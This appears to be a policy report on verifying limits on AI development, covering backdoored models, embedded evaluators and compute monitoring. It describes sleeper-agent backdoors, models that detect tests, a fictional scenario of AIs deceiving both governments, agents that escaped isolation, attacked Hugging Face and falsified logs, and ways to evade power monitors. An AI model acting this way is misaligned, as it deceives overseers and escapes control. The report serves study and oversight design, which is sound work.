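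The article also warns that such a system could be unintentionally unfair. Of the 113 states that submitted declarations, 74 kept them private. A model limited to public information would have the other 39 declarations but little information about the remaining states. It would therefore raise the most questions about the states that had been most open.

The American government has so far given few details. In December 2025 its senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, held an event in Geneva where he listed ways that AI might help, including with paperwork and screening DNA orders. The Trench reports that he spoke about effective verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The speakers also avoided an audience member's questions about how anyone would establish that such a system worked.

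By August 2026 the proposal had made little visible progress in the convention's working group. When that month's session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran about attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification, and India asked that any arrangement treat all parties equally. The session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

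### What a distrustful state would ask to see

If the United States built such a system and offered it to everyone, a state that distrusted Washington would have to examine much more than the finished program.

| What it would examine | What it would worry about |
|---|---|
| The weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves | The builder may have trained in a hidden exception for itself or a friend |
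| The training data | The data may teach the model to find one country's laboratories suspicious and another's normal |
| The inputs | The operator may leave out an image, or someone may plant false documents |
| The updates | A new version may behave differently from the one that everyone tested |
| The people and computers that run it | Someone may change a result before publishing it, or copy the secrets that states submit |

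Some of these worries have partial remedies. A program can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and a change to even one weight would almost certainly produce a different fingerprint. Two states could compare fingerprints to confirm that they were running the model they had both examined. They could then give their copies the same inputs and compare the answers.

The builder may not want to share the weights, because they might belong to a company that spent billions of dollars on them, or because a rival could use them to build something dangerous. A state that submits confidential records needs to know that the model will not pass them on. The memory-wiping AI inspector that the Institute for Progress describes is much like the box with two lights. It would raise the same conflict between authentication and certification, but the computer inside would be far more complicated.

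Duplicates of a model would be much less useful than duplicates of a warhead detector, because every copy has the same weights. Anything the builder hid in one copy would be in all of them, so inspectors who took nine home would learn no more than they would from one.

### Why passing every test is not enough

Warhead inspectors worry that an instrument could contain a switch that activates only when the host wants it to. An AI model can also have such a switch, and it might not be a separate part that someone could find and remove.

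In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment for which they deliberately built such models. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied the usual methods for training out bad behaviour, but the hidden behaviour survived in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked the behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

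Testing can miss behaviour like this because the builder chooses when it appears. Suppose a model overlooks a violation in one case in a million. Inspectors who try 10,000 cases at random have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If the trigger is a secret password, such as a string of characters in a file name, they have practically no chance. A low failure rate is less reassuring than usual here because the builder can put the password in whichever file it wants the model to pass.

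More time for testing may not solve the problem. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The proof does not establish the same for the large models a treaty might use.

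Other results are more encouraging. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported that a simple measurement of activity inside the models could show when they were about to misbehave. In 2025 the company gave four teams a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not, so access helps a great deal. However, the researchers in these experiments had planted the behaviour themselves and were not a government trying to deceive a rival's best engineers.

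A model might also behave badly without anyone having planned it. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could often detect when they were being tested, which a 6502 processor and a gamma-ray detector cannot do. A model that behaves differently under test could mislead its own builder, so an honest government might vouch for an untrustworthy instrument.

### A thought experiment from fiction

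*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 as a serious attempt at forecasting, imagines how this could go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war, and both rely on AI systems far more capable than people. The two governments agree to let those systems design a common successor whose first duty will be to keep the peace. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that enforce the treaty, and both test the new chips at every stage.

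In the story, American officials believe that the new system is secretly loyal to the United States because their own AI has assured them so. Chinese officials have received a similar assurance from theirs. Both assurances are false, because the two AI systems have designed the successor to serve their own aims.

The governments in *AI 2027* use several of the remedies from warhead inspection, including joint design and testing by both sides. These fail because no person understands what the designers have made. The British and Norwegian engineers could open their box and explain every part to one another, but each government in the scenario asks its own AI to explain the design, so the only experts it can consult have a stake in the outcome. The scenario shows that joint construction offers little protection unless people on each side can check the work, though it is not evidence that AI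 systems would behave this way.

### Findings that people can check

An AI model can still help with verification if people can check its findings for themselves. Suppose it searches a million satellite images and picks out one building that looks like an undeclared factory. Analysts from any country can look at the same image, and inspectors can ask to visit the building. It hardly matters who built the model, because its finding, like B's accusation in the missile example, only shows the inspectors where to look.

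If the model finds nothing, however, there is no flagged image to examine. The state may have complied, or the builder may have trained the model to ignore violations. A state that distrusts the builder would have to search the same images again with its own model. Governments that could not afford one would need someone else to do the search for them.

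## How far do AI developers and governments still vouch for themselves?

A state that promised to limit AI would have to declare what its companies were doing, and it would learn most of that from the companies. At the end of 2026, the developers of the most advanced models still make most of the measurements themselves, although a few outsiders have begun to examine the results from inside the companies.

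### Safety frameworks and system cards

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran and the results. The developer chooses and pays for the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold in its framework.

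A developer can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a revision that took effect in February 2026. According to press reports, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing while others continue is risky, as it was for the rival in the earlier example of AI caps, but a pledge that a developer can withdraw gives other developers little reason to hold back.

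Honest reports can also fail to settle how risky an AI system is. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a safety test may have learned only how to pass it.

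### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, some of them unreleased, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The new arrangement would let evaluators work inside the companies, near staff and records.

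Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove confidential details, and METR can publicly object to the removals.

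METR published its first results three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that can publish such a disagreement is more useful than one that only confirms the company's view.

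However, outsiders could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR, just as anyone outside a warhead inspection would have to trust the people who saw the light turn green.

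OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and was due to start in early December. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

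Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce does not have "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

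Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. No evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

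Both companies choose their evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Evaluators that take no fee have less reason to please a company, but they may still want it to invite them back. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is some evidence that it is not merely a friendly auditor, but it does not address Gyges's objection about authority.

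### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested how much outsiders can learn when something goes wrong. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

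OpenAI published a technical report in late August, alongside findings from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. These findings meant that outsiders did not have to rely on OpenAI alone for an account of how the agents had coordinated.

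Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, at first had two days at OpenAI, and eventually six. Even if they had read for eight hours on each of the six days, each would have needed to get through about eight messages or files a minute. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms came from the investigators themselves.

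The attacking agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In an ordinary inspection, investigators worry that the company may have altered its records. Here they also had to consider whether the AI systems had done so without the company's knowledge.

OpenAI later fired three employees who worked on safety. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and a colleague believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with evaluators. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

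An OpenAI agent also breached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only after a delay. A government in that position relies on a foreign company, or that company's government, to tell it what happened. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has yet tested.

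### What self-assessment does well

OpenAI could act within hours of learning that its agents were responsible, while the outside findings took more than five weeks. Its engineers understood the evaluation and had the agents' records. Access matters especially for faults that appear before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

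Developers can also examine evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. An outside body that took over all their testing would need its own experts, secure offices and a lot of computing power, and would still have to ask the developers how their systems worked. Even a strong inspectorate would probably leave most routine testing to the companies and repeat some of it itself.

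Companies also sometimes report their own failures. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was believable because it harmed the company. A developer's announcement that it has slowed down is harder to interpret, since it may win public goodwill. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would have little evidence beyond such announcements.

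The victim of the Hugging Face attack had its own security staff and reasons to complain. A company that secretly exceeded a cap on training compute would not break into anyone's computers, so outsiders might not notice, and the company would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Voluntary promises and laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, oversight by a board committee, and a partnership with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not specify who will fund the evaluators or how much they will see, so a company can keep its promise while controlling most of what its evaluator learns.

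OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. Trump has praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that his company supported these laws but that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block releases, which Congress has not granted.

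OpenAI also answers to a nonprofit foundation. Under commitments to state attorneys general, the foundation kept control over safety decisions when the company restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the foundation is not exercising enough oversight. The commitments to the attorneys general might give a state official grounds to act, but they concern how OpenAI governs itself and do not limit the size of the models it may train.

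The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission when the training compute for such a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. It must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, have it withdrawn, or fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

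The company still makes the first calculation of its training compute, but its figure is no longer final. It may use even a hundred times the threshold amount if it meets the duties that apply above the threshold. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Agents that caused trouble during development, as OpenAI's did, might therefore fall outside the Commission's main powers.

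### Washington, Beijing and Shenzhen

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that neither measure includes verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building measures, like the American-Soviet hotline of 1963.

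A channel of this kind can still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, both governments would want to prevent a misunderstanding from leading to war, so an American warning would carry some weight even without an inspection. Their interests would diverge if the American government were asked whether it had exceeded a limit.

A government also cannot warn another government about an incident it hasn't heard about. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo as saying that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The delay over the Medicare portal shows why both steps are needed, since an incident can reach another country long before news of it arrives.

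After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Even a written commitment would be hard to verify, because a foreign observer cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The commitment would restrict how armed forces use AI but leave developers free to build more capable systems. Trump also used the visit to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

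### Is anyone checking a limit on development?

| Arrangement | Who measures | Who judges | Who pays | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks and system cards | The company | The company | The company | Whatever the company's current policy provides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR examining its evidence | Both, separately | METR relies mainly on donations; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decides what to do |
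| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce | Both, separately | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing | A board committee sees the full findings; the public sees an edited report |
| White House accord | The company and an evaluator it chooses | The company and its evaluator | Not settled | No legal penalty |
| American state laws | The company, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | The company at first, then state officials | The company pays for its own tests | Possible fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
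| EU AI Act | The company, or the Commission and its experts | The Commission, subject to the courts | The company pays for its own tests, the EU for the Commission's | Fines or removal from the European market |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Each government, about its own incidents | Each government | Each government | Further talks, with no agreed penalty |

None of these arrangements sets an international limit on AI development, so none verifies one. Two of them produce measurements that could be used for such a limit. The EU collects figures for training compute, and METR has examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step towards verifying any commitment to slow down, but so far they have assessed risks and safety practices, not compliance with an agreed pace.

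If the American government told China today that its companies were observing a cap, it could offer little evidence beyond the companies' statements and a few edited reports. China could read METR's conclusions about Anthropic, but not most of the evidence behind them. It would also have to consider that Anthropic had invited METR and could ask it to leave.

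## How could limits on AI development be measured without trusting the developer?

Suppose two rival states have agreed to cap training compute, and a developer in one of them runs a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips. At the end of the year, the developer declares that no training run there exceeded the cap. A verifier, who may work for the rival state or an international body, wants to check this claim without relying on the developer's word or learning how its models work.

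*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the amount at which developers must notify the European Commission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction.

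### Counting the chips

The verifier starts with the hardware, because it limits how much work the site could have done. In training, an H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The shortest time for a run is

operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
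|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 128 | 2 days | 7 months |
| 1,600 | 4 hours | 18 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The draft would allow up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their owner would need five years to break the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting chips is almost enough to verify that rule. But the owner could complete a run above 10²² FLOP, which requires approval, in less than three weeks. The data centre with 10,000 chips could break the ban between weekly inspections.

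Counting chips takes no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that report, this could begin almost immediately if governments agreed to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms.

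From a correct chip count, the verifier can calculate the most computing that the site could have done. In a year, 10,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 120 times the cap. The developer might have used all of that capacity to run finished models for customers (inference), or it might have used three days of it for an illegal training run.

### Recording the traffic

Code and data must enter the data centre before a training run, and the finished model is of limited use to the developer until its outputs can leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would calculate a fingerprint of all the traffic, of the same kind that can identify a model's weights, and record the time. The verifier could later ask the developer to produce files that match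 the fingerprints.

Devices deeper inside the data centre would reveal more, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. But at the speeds that Baker and colleagues consider, a single network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data as they passed. Tapping the links between individual chips would also require redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the building.

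A record made at the boundary shows that certain data crossed it at certain times. Inspectors would still have to look for unlisted cables and stop people from carrying disks out. The record also cannot show what the chips did with the data, and a developer could disguise a forbidden model as something harmless before sending it out.

### Committing to a log

The developer therefore has to account for the traffic by keeping a log of every job, with the code, the data and, for training runs, checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). It keeps the log secret but gives the verifier a fingerprint of it, which Harack and colleagues call a cryptographic commitment. If the developer later rewrites an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint.

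A commitment stops the developer from changing its account, but the account may have been false from the start.

### Repeating a random sample of the work

The verifier tests the log by picking segments at random and repeating the work on computers it trusts. For a training run, it loads one checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

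If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks will find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The number of segments that need checking hardly depends on the length of the log. If 10,000 chips produce a log of a million equal segments in a year, 300 segments are 0.03 per cent of the work, which three of those chips could repeat in a year.

One training run at the cap would use about 0.8 per cent of the data centre's yearly capacity. If the developer hid the run by falsifying that share of segments, 300 checks would have about a 91 per cent chance of finding a false segment, and 575 checks about a 99 per cent chance.

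The verifier must choose which segments of the log to check. If the developer chooses, it can hand over only accurate segments, and the chance of detection falls to zero whether the sample has 300 segments or 3,000. The verifier must also draw the sample after the developer has committed to the log. Otherwise the developer could put false entries in segments it knew would not be checked.

Random checks work poorly when a deception needs only a few false segments. A developer could join pieces of several real training runs and present them as one, so that only the segments at the joins were false. With five false segments in a million, 300 random checks would have less than a 1 in 600 chance of finding any. Baker and colleagues suggest also testing every segment in ways that take little computation, such as looking for abrupt changes in the model.

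The developer could also write code that appears to train a model but copies in results prepared beforehand. The verifier can make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the data. Researchers have done few experiments on these defences. The verifier also can't fix a random order in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

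Rerunning an honest developer's computation may not reproduce the result exactly, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or in two runs on the same chip. The verifier therefore has to accept near matches, and must again balance missed violations against false accusations when it decides how close a match must be.

### Where to repeat the work

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, because the developer would not send its models to a rival's computers and the verifier would not trust results from the developer's own. The developer would send its code, data and models to the centre in encrypted form. The computers there would confirm that these matched the developer's earlier commitments, run the verifier's tests, and release only the results. The verifier could also keep its tests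 secret so that the developer could not prepare for them.

Baker and colleagues describe how two parties could guard a small computing facility. The verifier would supply and run the computers in an inner room. People the developer trusted would control the surrounding area, block radio signals, and make sure nobody left with a storage device. Information barriers for warheads have the same aim, but a room full of computers is much harder to inspect.

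### Accounting for every hour

A developer's log can be accurate in every entry and still omit an illegal run. The verifier must therefore compare the logged work with the total work the chips could have done. Electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active. Working out how much computation they did in that time is harder, because chips may achieve anything from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical maximum.

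Suppose the 10,000 chips were active for 30 days and the logged work averages 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, but the verifier's engineers think 4 × 10¹⁴ was achievable. The verifier couldn't tell from these figures whether the developer's code was slightly inefficient or whether it ran at full speed and the developer used the chips for unlogged work for an eighth of the month. An eighth of the month's capacity is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to break the cap.

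More detailed power measurements can help detect AI training. When chips train a model together, they calculate, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method of detecting this rhythm on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs using two or more meter readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

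Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the rhythm worked against five-minute observations. The operator could vary the amount of work in each step, which made up to 73 per cent of those observations show nothing unusual. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small training runs, varying the work also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model.

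In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current on real hardware, using a coil that senses it from outside the cable. He then fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work so that it would flag anything that looked different. The resulting monitor detected all 188 episodes in which he had hidden training among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

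One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. But if 10,000 monitors each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitor can treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. To prevent this, the verifier would have to supervise the recording, which again requires access to the building.

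Sensors of this kind are most useful at a site where the developer has promised to run only inference, because any training there is a violation. If the developer may train models below the cap, the verifier also needs the log to work out how large each run was.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A developer could pass all these checks and do the forbidden training in another building. The design for fingerprinting traffic explicitly does not cover this problem. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a developer could spread secret training across many buildings.

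Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from the factory to their destruction. Suppose the factories' records list two million chips, and a state has secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 600 randomly chosen chips, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be missing.

This works only for chips in the records. Chips sold before the agreement might be hard to trace, and a state might have a secret factory. For these cases the verifier would need satellite images, suppliers' accounts or informants. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might talk.

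### Six ways to check

A cheater will choose the step where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest step. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six largely independent approaches, each of which could in principle cover every step.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Flaws in the chips, and suppliers the verifier does not trust |
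| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | A margin of error that could hide a violation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in private | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
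| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Security features in chips could give the most precise evidence, but their record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these features. Fixing a flaw might mean replacing the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for four million H100s. Both sides would also worry about deliberate backdoors, as China did with the H20.

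The approaches that rely on employees could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 287 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent, but it would fall to 18 per cent if the developer told only 20 people. The real figure could be even lower, since a developer would choose those 20 for their loyalty.

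### What exists at the end of 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of this system but not the whole. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects from the middle of the year. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps and reruns work from one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. This is the developers' own description, so the attackers' results will be better evidence of how well the tools perform.

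The gateway for fingerprinting traffic is still a schematic design, and the neutral data centre is a proposal. The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Equipment is another obstacle, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a cluster suitable for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

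The Institute proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead with industry. It would fund research, give teams access to hardware, and coordinate construction of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest in which teams signed mock agreements about the use of small clusters and could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The contest would test verification tools better than demonstrations by their own designers, who have less reason to look for flaws.

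In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. But new security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply.

Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They also said most of the methods they examined needed years of research. These periods begin when governments or companies commit serious money and staff, so the estimates do not provide a date by which the tools will be ready.

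### Would full access for auditors be enough?

Much of the verification equipment exists to protect the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can see a chip in its rack does not need technology to verify its location.

One proposed way to prevent large training runs is fairly simple. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. The links would be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the groups to train a model together efficiently. A single group would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations. The method would require minor changes to existing equipment and regular access to the building, but no access to the developer's code.

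Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue for much fuller access in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read code, messages, work logs and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use such records to enforce rules that cannot be checked with a power meter, such as a ban on AI agents starting training runs by themselves.

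The Institute for Progress thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It sees this as a reason to develop better verification tools. It warns that without them, an agreement to slow the most dangerous work could turn into a halt to AI development in general.

The two sides therefore disagree more about whether states would accept inspection than about whether it could work. Choussat and Khoja think states would lose little by accepting it, because AI companies' secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and talk, and foreign governments can bribe them or hack their computers.

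That argument is weaker if companies improve their security, as the Institute wants them to. Spies may also get only part of what inspectors could read openly. If American models are about eight months ahead, as the Institute estimates, Chinese inspectors would learn more than American ones.

Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors did not learn how the warheads worked, and reading an AI company's code is closer to reading a warhead's design.

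Inspectors would also depend heavily on the company's own records, which it might falsify with its government's help. They could compare the records with the machines they inspect, and a large deception would need many employees to cooperate. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI agents, possibly the company's own, could search the records for possible violations. A company that wanted to cheat could train its agents to overlook the evidence.

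States that want only to cap training compute could verify the cap without inspecting the whole lab. Counting chips, installing cameras and meters, and restricting connections all require entry to the data centre, but not access to the research code. Limits on research would need something closer to whole-lab inspection. In either case, much would depend on who employed the inspectors.

### When the cap no longer limits what matters

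A cap on training compute limits what AI models can do only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed falls tenfold each year, as the Institute for Progress thinks it may, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train when the agreement began could be matched with 10²² two years later. The owner of 16 unmonitored chips could then train a model of the same capability in 18 days instead of five years, even if the verifier had counted every chip correctly.

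States could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to monitor more and more small sites. MIRI's draft agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, informants and intelligence. Inspectors would verify that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

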